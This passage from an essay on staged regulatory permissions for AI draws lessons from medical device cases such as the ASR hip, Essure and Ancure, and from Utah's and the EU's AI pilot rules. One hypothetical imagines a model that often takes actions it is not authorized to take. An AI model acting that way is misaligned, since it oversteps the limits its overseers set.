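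That 91% would fail the thresholds in the table, but the thresholds may be too high. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors agree on only about nine renewals in ten, software as good as either of them could never reach 98%. The state would do better to assess how serious each disagreement was, as it did in its early reports on Doctronic, which put the known cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk".

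The state has also tightened the pilot as it learned more. It originally let the software advance after 250 renewals in total, but now requires 250 within each group of medications. Under the old rule, a good record with blood pressure pills could have led to unsupervised renewals of antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the approved list.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) was much less satisfied. It complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterward, and 11 of its 14 members urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with Utah's AI policy office. According to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew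 of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026), three pilots the state approved in October could eventually provide care without human review. This will make the board's concern about supervision more pressing.

Utah's rules on promotion are looser than those for investigational devices. Nolla may advertise as long as it does not imply that the state endorses its product. However, its user terms cannot disclaim liability for harm the software causes.

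### Testing in real-world conditions under the EU AI Act

Device law and Utah's pilots both cover narrow products, but the method can also be used outside medicine. Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems on real people before putting them on the market. These include software for hiring, grading students and judging whether someone qualifies for credit.

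A company must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to another six. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules from August 2, 2026.

People in the test must generally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. Law enforcement tests don't need consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved. Qualified staff must oversee the test. The company must report any serious incident and fix the problem immediately, or suspend the test until it has.

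The most distinctive rule is that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Suppose a company tests software that ranks job applicants. If the software wrongly ranks a qualified person last, a recruiter can ignore the ranking and interview that person. This remedy works only while the job is still open, so the company would need to check rankings before anyone acts on them.

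A good test of whether a use suits an early stage is whether it can be reversed. A lending recommendation usually can be, but an automatic payment to a stranger often cannot, and advice on breaking into a company's network never can.

### Risks that come with the model

The main objection to licensing uses alone is that criminals will not apply for a license. Suppose regulators have carefully tested an acne adviser, a school tutor and a program that checks invoices, all of which run on one developer's hosted model. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can ignore those products and send requests to the model directly. If the developer has published the weights, the criminal can also remove the model's safeguards.

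Each license holder would also not have much reason to look for dangerous capabilities in the underlying model. The company behind the acne adviser needs to show that its product won't give advice on other subjects, but it does not need to know how well the model can find flaws in a hospital's software. The June order on frontier AI reflects this problem, since it identifies covered models by their cyber capabilities, regardless of how customers plan to use them.

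The best reply is to combine licenses for uses with a narrow set of rules for models. AI Now does not propose leaving base models unregulated, and it suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide than the FDA because financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system as well as failures at individual firms. A regulator could test every frontier model for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave bad prescriptions and unfair rankings to the authorities that license the relevant uses. The EU already does something similar, with duties for general-purpose models and separate rules for high-risk uses.

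A short list also weakens AI Now's objection to evaluating base models. A regulator does not have to predict every harm to measure whether a model can break into a test network. But the list will miss dangers nobody has thought of, and a gradual release would be most useful for catching those.

For a hosted model, a regulator could require a license to use its most dangerous capability. For example, the developer might block most customers from generating working attack code but allow it for security teams whose identity and purpose it has verified. The regulator would then have a stated use, a known group of users and an outcome to measure, such as how often a verified team's requests led to a repaired flaw. This would work only while the block held and the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

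## Harms that device staging caught before wide sale

Supporters of staged permissions assume that a small, supervised group of users will reveal a serious problem before a product spreads. Medical devices offer an unusually direct test of this assumption because, for many years, a company could often sell a device in Europe while American patients could get it only in a study. Doctors therefore sometimes encountered the same fault under both systems.

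### The ASR hip

In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling an all-metal artificial hip called the ASR in Europe. It came in two versions with the same metal socket cup. The resurfacing version capped the top of the thigh bone, and the ASR XL replaced the whole joint. Surgeons hoped that metal would outlast the plastic in ordinary artificial hips. Cohen (2011) reports in *Out of joint*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, that European rules then did not require tests in patients, and that DePuy tested wear on laboratory simulators.

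The cup turned out to be too shallow. Its edge rubbed against the metal head and shed particles that destroyed muscle and other soft tissue around the joint. A surgical researcher who studied the implant told Cohen that problems in some patients first appeared about two years after the operation.

In the United States, the two versions took different routes.

| | ASR resurfacing | ASR XL total hip |
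|---|---|---|
| Route | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance in 2005 |
| Clinical study required before sale | Yes, under an investigational device exemption | No |
| Outcome | FDA refused approval in August 2009 | On sale until the recall of August 2010 |
| Patients needing a repeat operation within five years, in British data | 12% | 13% |

The clinical study of the resurfacing version found a high fracture rate. Cohen cites a French health agency document that put it at 4.9% over two years, although experienced surgeons should see no more than about 1% a year. Only a quarter of the patients were women, who tended to do worse with the implant, so the study probably understated the problem. FDA reviewers noticed that a surgeon with long experience of the technique had the highest fracture rate and asked DePuy to explain. DePuy asked a marketing representative to draft answers for the surgeon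 to sign.

The FDA's refusal letter stayed confidential until 2012. Meier (2012), in *Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request*, reports that most of it dealt with weaknesses in DePuy's study data. Reviewers also found the concentration of metal in some patients' blood "concerning" and noted that the implant was performing somewhat worse abroad than DePuy's figures indicated. In Johnson & Johnson's *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR® Hip System* (2012), the head of DePuy denied that the FDA had found a safety problem. He said the agency had asked for more data and that DePuy withdrew its application for business reasons. The letter could be read that way, but Meier also describes a 2009 email in which a DePuy executive told colleagues that the FDA had refused approval because too many implants failed early in clinical trials.

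The refusal probably spared some Americans a second operation. *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement* cites a review of Australia's joint registry in which 10.9% of ASR resurfacings needed a repeat operation within five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacings. At those rates, every 1,000 Americans who received the ASR instead of a competing product would have had about 70 extra operations. It is hard to estimate how many more Americans would have received the ASR if it had been approved, because demand for resurfacing was falling, American surgeons could already use a rival that the FDA had approved in 2006, and some of them implanted the ASR off-label anyway.

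The ASR XL shows more clearly what happens without the study. The New York Times (2012) reports that about 93,000 people worldwide received one of the two versions, roughly a third of them (about 31,000) in the United States. If nearly all of those Americans had the XL and the British failure rate applied to them, about 4,000 would have needed a repeat operation within five years. At the usual rate of about 1% a year, about 1,550 would have. The XL had reached the market through a long series of comparisons with older products. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) identifies 95 different devices in its ancestry.

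The Australian registry, like the American study, gave warning of the fault. By 2007 it had found that 5.16% of ASR resurfacings needed a repeat operation within two years. Cohen cites a presentation in which the registry's director said that it had warned DePuy and Australian regulators 17 times between 2007 and 2009. So staging did not find the fault much earlier than careful monitoring of ordinary sales did. The main difference was what officials could do with an unclear result. The FDA only had to decide that DePuy had not shown its implant to be safe and effective. In Britain, where the implant was already on sale, surgeons who asked the regulator to ban it in April 2010 said officials told them that they would be sued. The regulator denied that such a threat would influence it. By the time DePuy recalled the ASR that August, almost all of the devices were already inside patients, and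 DePuy Orthopaedics said that very few remained on the market.

This is good evidence for requiring permission, but the case shows two gaps in the American system. DePuy did not have to tell British regulators about the FDA's refusal, and a principal researcher in the study said nobody had told him either. Meier reports that within weeks of the letter, DePuy executives had planned to phase out the implant while selling the remaining stock. The XL, which had the same cup, stayed on sale in the United States for another year.

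A staged permission for AI could have both gaps. Suppose a regulator keeps a model limited to 200 users because the model often takes actions it isn't authorized to take. The developer could still sell a smaller model, trained in the same way, that falls below the threshold for review. It could also sell the original model in a country whose officials don't know about the decision. To prevent this, the regulator would need the power to reopen decisions about related models and to share its findings abroad.

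### Renal denervation

Renal denervation mostly fell short of its early results. In this procedure, a doctor passes a catheter through an artery to the kidneys and uses heat to damage nearby nerves, in the hope of lowering blood pressure. In the first human study, SYMPLICITY HTN-1, systolic pressure in the initial 45 patients had fallen by about 22 mmHg after six months. SYMPLICITY HTN-2 then randomly assigned 106 patients to the procedure or their usual treatment. Pressure fell by 32 mmHg with the procedure and hardly changed without it. By comparison, a single blood pressure drug typically lowers pressure by about 10 mmHg.

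HTN-1 had no control group, and everyone in HTN-2 knew who had received the procedure. SYMPLICITY HTN-3, the pivotal US trial, enrolled 535 patients, about a third of whom received a sham procedure in which doctors took images of the kidney arteries but left the nerves alone. Patients did not know which procedure they had undergone. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by about 14 mmHg in the treated group and 12 mmHg in the sham group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

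More than four-fifths of the apparent benefit therefore also appeared in people whose nerves were untouched. One likely reason is that doctors enrolled patients when their readings were especially high, and such readings tend to fall later even without treatment. Patients may also have taken their pills more reliably once a research team was watching them.

Medtronic, the manufacturer, announced the result in January 2014. The device was already on sale in Europe and elsewhere. If the FDA had accepted the first two studies, many Americans could have had an irreversible procedure that did little for them. The trial did not find a serious safety problem, so the harm it prevented was mainly useless treatment and its cost.

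Medtronic later redesigned the catheter to treat more of each artery and tested it on patients who were not taking blood pressure drugs. In a sham-controlled trial of 331 of these patients, published in 2020, the procedure lowered average 24-hour systolic pressure by about 4 mmHg more than the sham did. Another trial, in patients who kept taking their drugs, missed its main goal. The FDA approved Medtronic's system and a competitor's in November 2023. The early studies had exaggerated the benefit several times over, but HTN-3 had also made the treatment look less promising than it was, and approval came almost ten years after HTN-3's result.

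The first study closely monitored a small group of 45 patients, as supporters of staging recommend, but its results were still misleading. Limiting exposure put fewer people at risk, but researchers needed a control group to find out whether the treatment worked. An AI developer could make the same mistake. If 20 hospitals report fewer software failures after they start using a new model, the model may be the reason, or their engineers may have started paying more attention to old software. The developer could find out by giving the model to ten of the hospitals first and comparing them with the other ten.

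### The Nanostim pacemaker

The Nanostim was a pacemaker about the size of a AAA battery. Doctors placed it inside the heart through a vein, which avoided the wires that often cause trouble in ordinary pacemakers. It went on sale in Europe in 2013 but remained investigational in the United States, where patients could get it only by joining a trial.

Results from 526 of those patients appeared in 2015. Researchers followed the first 300 for six months. The pacemaker worked as intended in 90% of them, and about 1 in 15 had a serious complication related to the device. These results were encouraging for a new kind of implant, and they showed no sign of a battery problem.

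In October 2016 the manufacturer, St. Jude Medical, warned doctors that some batteries had failed, and it stopped further implants. A patient whose heart depends on a pacemaker can faint or die if the device stops. Doctors had implanted 1,423 of the devices worldwide, and a later review counted 34 battery failures, or 2.4%. The failures occurred on average about three years after implantation, so a six-month analysis could not have caught them. The first patients to reach three years were mostly the early recipients in Europe.

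US rules kept the number of Americans with a Nanostim fairly low, but partly by luck, because the battery fault surfaced while the FDA's decision was still pending. The FDA had approved a competing wireless pacemaker in April 2016 and could plausibly have approved the Nanostim at around the same time. If 10,000 Americans had then received one, about 240 would have had a battery failure at the rate seen worldwide. The FDA did not approve a redesigned successor, the Aveir, until 2022.

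A stage can catch a fault only if it lasts longer than the fault takes to appear. The ASR's fault took about two years to appear, and the Nanostim's took about three. Few people would accept stages that long for AI models, which may be obsolete within 15 months. Many faults in a model should appear much sooner, because even a small group of users can give it thousands of tasks in a week. But if a model writes software with a subtle security flaw, nobody may notice until an attacker finds it a year later. A 90-day stage would probably miss that flaw, just as the six-month analysis missed the Nanostim's battery problem.

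### Neuralink's changes between patients

Neuralink makes a brain implant that lets paralyzed people control a computer by thinking about moving. A surgical robot inserts 64 electrode-carrying threads, each finer than a hair, into the brain. The company's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received the implant in January 2024 at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix, as part of an early feasibility study.

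Neuralink's first participant could soon move a cursor with his thoughts. But within weeks, some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain, which left fewer working electrodes and worsened his control. Neuralink recovered much of the lost performance by changing the software that interpreted the remaining signals. For the second participant, who had surgery that summer, the surgical team reduced brain movement during the operation and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. The company later said that none of his threads had retracted.

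The gap between Neuralink's first two patients limited how many people a problem with the implant's threads could affect, as staging is supposed to do. Only one person had the implant when the problem appeared, and he was not injured. If the company had operated on 20 people in the first month, many of them might have lost threads, and replacing an implant means another brain operation.

The first stage may also have revealed a problem the company could have prevented. Reuters reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that Neuralink already knew from animal tests that the threads might retract but had judged the risk too low to justify a redesign. Implanting the device in a patient may still have been the only way to learn how much retraction would matter in practice. But if the account is right, the first stage confirmed a weakness the company already knew about. A regulator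 that reads the full record of earlier testing could ask the company to fix such a weakness before that stage begins.

The company has continued to change the operation. Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026* (2026) reports that surgeons used to cut through or remove part of the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and that the threads can now pass through it. This should make surgery less invasive, but results from ten patients who had the old operation are of little use for predicting how often the new one causes bleeding or infection. AI developers face the same problem when they retrain a model between stages, because some of the evidence from the previous stage then comes from a different product.

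Enrollment has grown slowly. Twelve people had received implants by late 2025, according to Basenor, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) put the number at 21 in January 2026. Seven of the 21 had their operations at one London hospital between October and December, according to UCLH's *Seven GB-PRIME patients now participating in Neuralink trial* (2026). Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) relayed the latest count, 26 in June 2026, from a post on X. In mid-2024, Elon Musk had suggested that more than 1,000 people could have the implant by the end of 2026.

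Surgeons can improve a technique with twenty-six patients, but that is far too few to reveal an uncommon complication. The first patient has had his implant for less than three years, and the Nanostim's batteries took about three years to fail.

### Devices approved first in Europe

Four cases chosen because they are informative cannot show how often American rules catch a problem, so it is better to compare many devices. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 heart, bone and joint, and nervous system devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010, searching for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

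An alert or recall affected 62 of the 232 devices that Europe approved first (27%), compared with 11 of the 77 that the United States approved first (14%). After adjusting for factors such as device type and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the Europe-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of safety problems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true ratio could be fairly modest or very large.

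This is the best comparative evidence in favor of the American system, but it has a serious selection problem. Of the 232 Europe-first devices, 103 (44%) did not receive US approval. Some of their makers may have avoided the FDA because they knew their evidence was weak. Others may have planned to apply but given up after the device caused trouble in Europe. In either case, the device would count against Europe even if the FDA had never examined it. The higher rate therefore reflects companies' decisions about where to sell as well as the quality of each region's review.

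The sample also favors products that companies wanted to publicize, because Hwang and colleagues found the devices through press releases and other announcements. Doctors' behavior also complicates the comparison. Hwang told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European sales of a device tend to stay low until trial results come out, so early approval in Europe may have exposed fewer people than the dates suggest.

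Recalls are an awkward measure of safety. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, an analysis of 28,556 devices on the US market, found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of those with 510(k) clearance. Premarket approval covers riskier products, and regulators more often require companies to keep studying them after sale, so the higher rate doesn't show that this stricter review makes devices more dangerous. Reporting habits also change. Kramer and colleagues describe a British study in which the annual number of safety notices from manufacturers rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. Devices can't have become 12 times as dangerous in four years, so most of the increase probably came from better reporting.

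An industry-funded comparison reached a different conclusion from Hwang's. MPO (2011), a trade magazine, reported that Europe and the United States each averaged 21 serious recalls a year from 2005 to 2009. This is weaker evidence because it compares totals without adjusting for the number of devices or patients in each region. For the United States, it also counts only Class I recalls, the most serious category. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (UNI FEMORAL)* (2011) puts the ASR XL recall one category lower. The comparison therefore omits one of the worst failures in the history of artificial hips, so it is not a good test of whether stricter rules prevent harm.

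Even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of all the American rules. The FDA required proof of effectiveness, demanded larger trials and reviewed the results itself, while many European devices needed none of these. Hwang's result fits the view that more evidence before sale leads to fewer problems afterward, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from exposing people to devices in stages, which is the part that staged permissions for AI would copy.

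### The FDA's list of 12 devices

The FDA made its own case in a 2012 report that describes 12 devices that reached European patients and proved dangerous or ineffective before they could win US approval, according to FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012). The list in the Star Tribune's *Dubious devices?* (2012) includes a sealant for lung incisions, a breast implant, a robotic drill for thigh bones, a glucose sensor and a breast cancer detector. At least some of these concerns were well founded. Sorenson and Drummond (2014) mention the lung sealant (PleuraSeal) and the ASR among products that companies had recently recalled in Europe.

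The report was part of a political argument. Congress was considering changes to device law, and industry groups were complaining that American review took too long. RAPS quotes William Maisel, a senior FDA official, as saying the agency was "anticipating questions about the type of data we ask for." The FDA had an obvious interest in examples that justified its requirements. Citeline's *FDA Will Not Broadly Release Report Criticizing EU Oversight* says the agency also chose not to distribute the report widely. That made the examples harder for outsiders to challenge.

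A list of failures also cannot show how often devices failed, because it leaves out the European devices that worked well and that Americans had to wait for. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 heart and blood vessel devices newly approved in Europe and found that only 7 also had FDA approval. Lack of American approval was therefore common, and by itself is weak evidence that a device was dangerous.

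Some products on the list later did well. The list included Zephyr, a valve for treating emphysema, and at least 12 brands of a device that closes a small hole between the heart's upper chambers. The FDA approved one of the hole-closing devices in 2016 and the Zephyr valve in 2018, after new trials identified the patients most likely to benefit. European patients could get these products years earlier, but their doctors knew much less about who should receive them.

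## Harms that device staging missed, and why

Americans have also been hurt by devices that went through the required human studies. Some studies had too few patients or no comparison group, and others ended too soon. Some companies changed a device without testing the new version on people, or hid what they knew. Larger early studies would have prevented only some of these failures.

### How much a small group can reveal

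Suppose a device seriously harms a fraction p of the people who receive it, and that each person's outcome is independent of the others. One person escapes harm with probability 1 − p, so all n people in a study escape with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after n people have had no trouble, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

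Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They recommend it for groups of more than 30. For 10 people, the rule gives 30%, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), gives 26%.

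| People studied | Highest plausible rate if no one is harmed | Chance of seeing a harm that affects 1% | Chance of seeing a harm that affects 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | About 3% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The 9.6% in the first row is 1 − 0.99^10, the chance of seeing at least one case among 10 patients when a device seriously harms 1 patient in 100. A study of that size will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. A company would need 299 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

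A regulator especially worried about deaths might want more than 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the formula that works for any confidence level. At 99% confidence, a true harm rate as high as 37% is still plausible after ten patients without harm.

A study can miss a harm for reasons other than having too few patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how long they followed the patients. Even when researchers see a harm, they may not be able to tell whether the device caused it.

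### Too few patients and no comparison group

The Wingspan stent is a mesh tube that doctors place in a narrowed brain artery to prevent another stroke. The FDA approved it in August 2005 under a humanitarian device exemption, a route for conditions that affect fewer than 4,000 Americans a year. *Trends in Intracranial Stenting Among Medicare Beneficiaries in the United States, 2006–2010* explains that this route waives the usual requirement to prove that a device is effective.

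According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit*, the main clinical evidence was a study of 45 patients, 44 of whom received the stent. Two of the 44 (4.5%) died or had a stroke on the treated side of the brain within 30 days. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 0.6% and 15.5%. The study had no control group, so the company compared the results with published results for similar patients.

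Much better evidence came from SAMMPRIS, a trial that began in November 2008 under an investigational device exemption. Chimowitz, Lynn and colleagues (2011), in *Stenting versus Aggressive Medical Therapy for Intracranial Arterial Stenosis*, randomly assigned 451 patients at 50 US sites to intensive medical treatment alone or with the stent. The medical treatment included two drugs to prevent clots, tight control of blood pressure and cholesterol, and help with exercising and quitting smoking.

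Within 30 days, 14.7% of the stent group had a stroke or died, compared with 5.8% of the other group. That is about one extra stroke or death for every 11 patients assigned to the stent. The trial's safety board recommended stopping enrollment in April 2011, when the Wingspan had been on the market for more than five years.

Finding this harm would not have required longer follow-up, since 25 of the 33 early strokes in the stent group occurred within a day of the procedure and the rest within six days. Doctors' inexperience probably wasn't the cause either, because the trial vetted them and the stroke rate did not fall as they treated more patients. Earlier studies of the Wingspan stent had reported 30-day rates of 4.4% to 9.6%. Chimowitz and colleagues suggest that their patients were at higher risk because all had severe narrowing and recent symptoms. Their neurologists may also have detected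 mild strokes that earlier researchers missed.

The lack of a control group was a more basic problem. In an older trial, 25% of similar patients on standard medical treatment had a stroke or died within a year, by the same measure that SAMMPRIS used. In SAMMPRIS, the figure was 20% with the stent and 12.2% without it. The stent would have looked helpful compared with the older trial, but it was worse than the best medical treatment then available. An uncontrolled study of 450 stent patients could have made doctors more confident in the wrong conclusion.

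The FDA's *Narrowed Indications for Use for the Stryker Wingspan Stent System* restricted the device in 2012 to patients who had had at least two strokes despite aggressive treatment, the latest more than seven days before the procedure. The FDA also ordered a follow-up study, WEAVE, in which 2.6% of the 152 patients who met the new criteria had a stroke or died within 72 hours. The FDA (2019) reported a higher rate among patients who did not meet the criteria. WEAVE suggests that choosing the right patients greatly reduces the danger, but it had no medical-treatment group, so it does not show that the stent is better than drugs.

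The evidence for the Wingspan was unusually thin, but many other device studies also lack a randomized control group. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* examined 165 pivotal trials of high-risk heart and blood vessel devices that the FDA approved from 2005 to 2020. Only 36% of the trials were randomized. *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* identified 52 treatment devices that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2023 using comparisons with past patients' results or preset performance targets. Such comparisons can be reasonable when doctors know how patients would fare without the device, but they are risky when other treatments are improving quickly, as they were for stroke.

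### Follow-up that ended too soon

Essure was a permanent birth control device. Doctors placed a small metal coil in each fallopian tube, and scar tissue grew around it and blocked the tube. According to the FDA's *Essure Case Report Form Re-Evaluation*, Essure's maker ran feasibility studies, then a Phase 2 trial and a larger pivotal trial. This is much the same sequence that supporters of staging recommend.

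The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) shows how quickly the evidence thinned out over time:

| Time relying on Essure | Women followed | Highest plausible rate of a problem that none of them had |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 632 | 0.5% |
| 24 months | 197 | 1.5% |
| 36 months | 34 | 8% |

None of these women became pregnant while relying on Essure. But the device was meant to last for life, and some of the women were only 21. If a problem usually appeared in the third year, it could have affected 8% of users without showing up among the 34 women followed that long. When the FDA approved Essure in November 2002, it acknowledged that the risks of long-term use were unknown.

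As a condition of approval, the company had to follow the women in its trials for five years. The FDA's *Essure Summary of Study Results extracted from PAS Study Status web page* records that the company submitted the final report on time in April 2008. There were still no pregnancies among women relying on the device, and 82% of the women in the pivotal trial remained in the study. In the first year of that trial, investigators had recorded 43 reports of back pain at least possibly related to Essure among 476 women. But without a comparison group of similar women who did not have the device, they could not tell how many of these reports were due to Essure.

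In February 2016, after many women had reported complications, the FDA ordered Bayer, which by then owned Essure, to run a study comparing the device with surgical sterilization. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of 2018, citing business reasons. RAPS's *Nearly all Essure devices returned to Bayer* reports that the study ended enrollment with 340 Essure patients and 788 women who had chosen surgery.

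MedTech Dive describes interim results from 2023, more than 20 years after Essure was approved. After sterilization, 23.9% of the Essure group had further gynecologic surgery, compared with 7.6% of the surgical group. Long-lasting pelvic or lower abdominal pain affected 14.4% of the Essure group and 10.2% of the surgical group. Abnormal bleeding was about equally common in both.

These results are concerning, but they do not measure precisely how much harm Essure caused. The women chose their own procedures, and half had left the study by 2023. Much of the difference in surgery came from Essure removals, which some women may have requested because of bad publicity. In a separate study, 19.5% of women had the device removed within ten years, some of them during unrelated operations, according to the FDA's *Information for Patients and Health Care Providers*.

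Enrolling a comparison group in 2002 and following it alongside the Essure patients could have given the FDA five-year comparative results by about 2008. This would have been better than keeping Essure off the market for ten years, which would have delayed a product that many women used without trouble.

### Whether companies complete required follow-up

Essure's five-year study was a post-approval study, which the FDA can require when it approves a high-risk device. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 313 such studies ordered between January 2007 and February 2015. By then, companies had completed 20% of them, 72% were still under way and 8% were inactive. Many of the studies were meant to last for years, so these figures don't show that most companies were breaking the rules. But patients were using many of the devices before the remaining questions had answers.

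The FDA can also order a surveillance study if it becomes concerned about a device already on sale, as it did for Essure in 2016. Of 392 such studies ordered between May 2008 and February 2015, 88% were inactive when the Government Accountability Office reviewed them, some because the company had stopped selling the device and others because several studies had been combined into one.

Completion is also a poor measure of what a study achieved. The FDA required a second post-approval study of Essure, on how well newly trained doctors could place it. The plan called for 800 women, but the FDA accepted results from 514. In 2022, the agency rated progress in the later comparison with surgery "inadequate" because too many women had stopped returning for visits. It dropped that rating in 2023 after Bayer tried to improve follow-up, even though the share of women who had left the study had risen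 from one-third to half.

The FDA has less leverage over a post-approval study than over a pre-approval one because the company can already sell its product. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it let a release expand before asking for the data.

### Changes that skipped human testing

Sprint Fidelis was a lead, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic made it thinner than earlier leads. If a lead breaks, the defibrillator may give the patient painful, unnecessary shocks or fail to give a lifesaving one.

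The FDA approved the Sprint Fidelis lead in 2004 as a supplement to its approval of an older lead. Medtronic tested the new design in the laboratory but did not have to run a new clinical trial. It stopped selling the lead in October 2007 because too many were breaking. By then, doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide, and Medtronic had identified five deaths that a broken lead might have contributed to.

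An ordinary clinical trial might not have prevented this. According to Medtronic's figures at the time, about 2.3% of Sprint Fidelis leads failed within 30 months, compared with 0.9% for an older lead. In a group of 100 patients followed that long, there would be a 90% chance of at least one failure with Sprint Fidelis, but also a 60% chance with the older lead, so doctors could have learned very little from one broken lead. A trial would have needed about 1,250 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

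Approval by supplement is common. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, counted 77 original approvals for pacemakers, defibrillators and related devices from 1979 to 2012. Those approvals led to 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 per original device. Many covered small changes, such as a new manufacturing step. But of 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 that went through the review used for significant changes, only 15 (23%) included new data from patients.

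Requiring a new trial for every supplement to a device's approval would be wasteful and would delay real improvements. But many modest changes can add up to a product very different from the one originally tested in patients. An AI developer might retrain its model every month and show each time that the new version differs only slightly from the last. A regulator could guard against this by also comparing each version with the one that went through the first stage, and requiring a new small release once the total change is large enough.

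### Harms that companies concealed

The Björk-Shiley convexo-concave heart valve had a disc that tilted to let blood through and two metal struts that held the disc in place. If one strut broke, the disc could escape and the patient could die within minutes or hours. The FDA approved the valve in 1979, and its maker, Shiley, stopped selling it in 1986. About 86,000 people received one worldwide. Doctors have reported more than 600 strut fractures, and about two-thirds of those patients died.

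The known fracture rate of Shiley's heart valve was about 0.7%, which a trial of a few dozen people would probably miss. But a strut did break during the clinical trials. Shiley treated the fracture as an isolated problem and won approval. In 1994 its parent company, Pfizer, agreed to pay $10.75 million to settle the Justice Department's claims that Shiley had lied to the FDA to get the valve approved.

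The Ancure graft is an even clearer case of concealment. Doctors used it to repair a bulging section of the body's main artery without open surgery. The FDA approved it in September 1999 after clinical studies. In ordinary use, its delivery system sometimes got stuck inside the patient. Some sales representatives advised doctors to break the handle and take the system out in pieces, a technique the FDA had not reviewed.

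EndoVascular Technologies, the Guidant subsidiary that made Ancure, pleaded guilty to ten felonies in June 2003 and agreed to pay $92.4 million. According to the Justice Department, it had sold 7,632 of the devices by March 2001 and reported 172 malfunctions to the FDA, but had failed to report another 2,628. The unreported cases included 12 deaths and 57 emergency conversions to open surgery. The FDA learned of the problem after employees wrote to it anonymously.

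Ancure malfunctioned so often that even a small study could have revealed the problem. If about a third of procedures involved a malfunction, a study of 10 patients would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. The company already had the evidence, so a larger study would have helped only if someone outside the company could see the results.

An AI developer usually controls the logs that would reveal a problem with its model. A regulator could ask early customers to report serious incidents to it directly, and compare their reports with the developer's. It could also protect employees who report concealment. The anonymous letter about Ancure shows how important such employees can be.

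### Reports that arrived late

Device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a product on the market may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked how often companies met that deadline, using 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022.

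BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

| When the report arrived | Number of reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports are known to have been late, or 16% of those with usable dates. Two-thirds of these late reports arrived more than six months after the company learned of the problem. BMJ Group's summary says companies submitted more than 1.2 million reports late, but that figure includes reports with unknown dates. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) quotes the paper's more careful description of these 1.2 million as "not demonstrably submitted" on time.

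The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Reports were late more often for the riskiest devices, at 22.4% for Class III and 6.9% for Class I. Three companies and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so a regulator could reduce the problem considerably by focusing on a few firms. Everhart and colleagues could not determine why the reports were late or whether the delays injured anyone.

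Even prompt reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance on drugs advises against using such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. In a staged release, the developer knows how many people have access, so a regulator could calculate the rate of harm if someone actively checked all of them.

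### What recall rates can and cannot show

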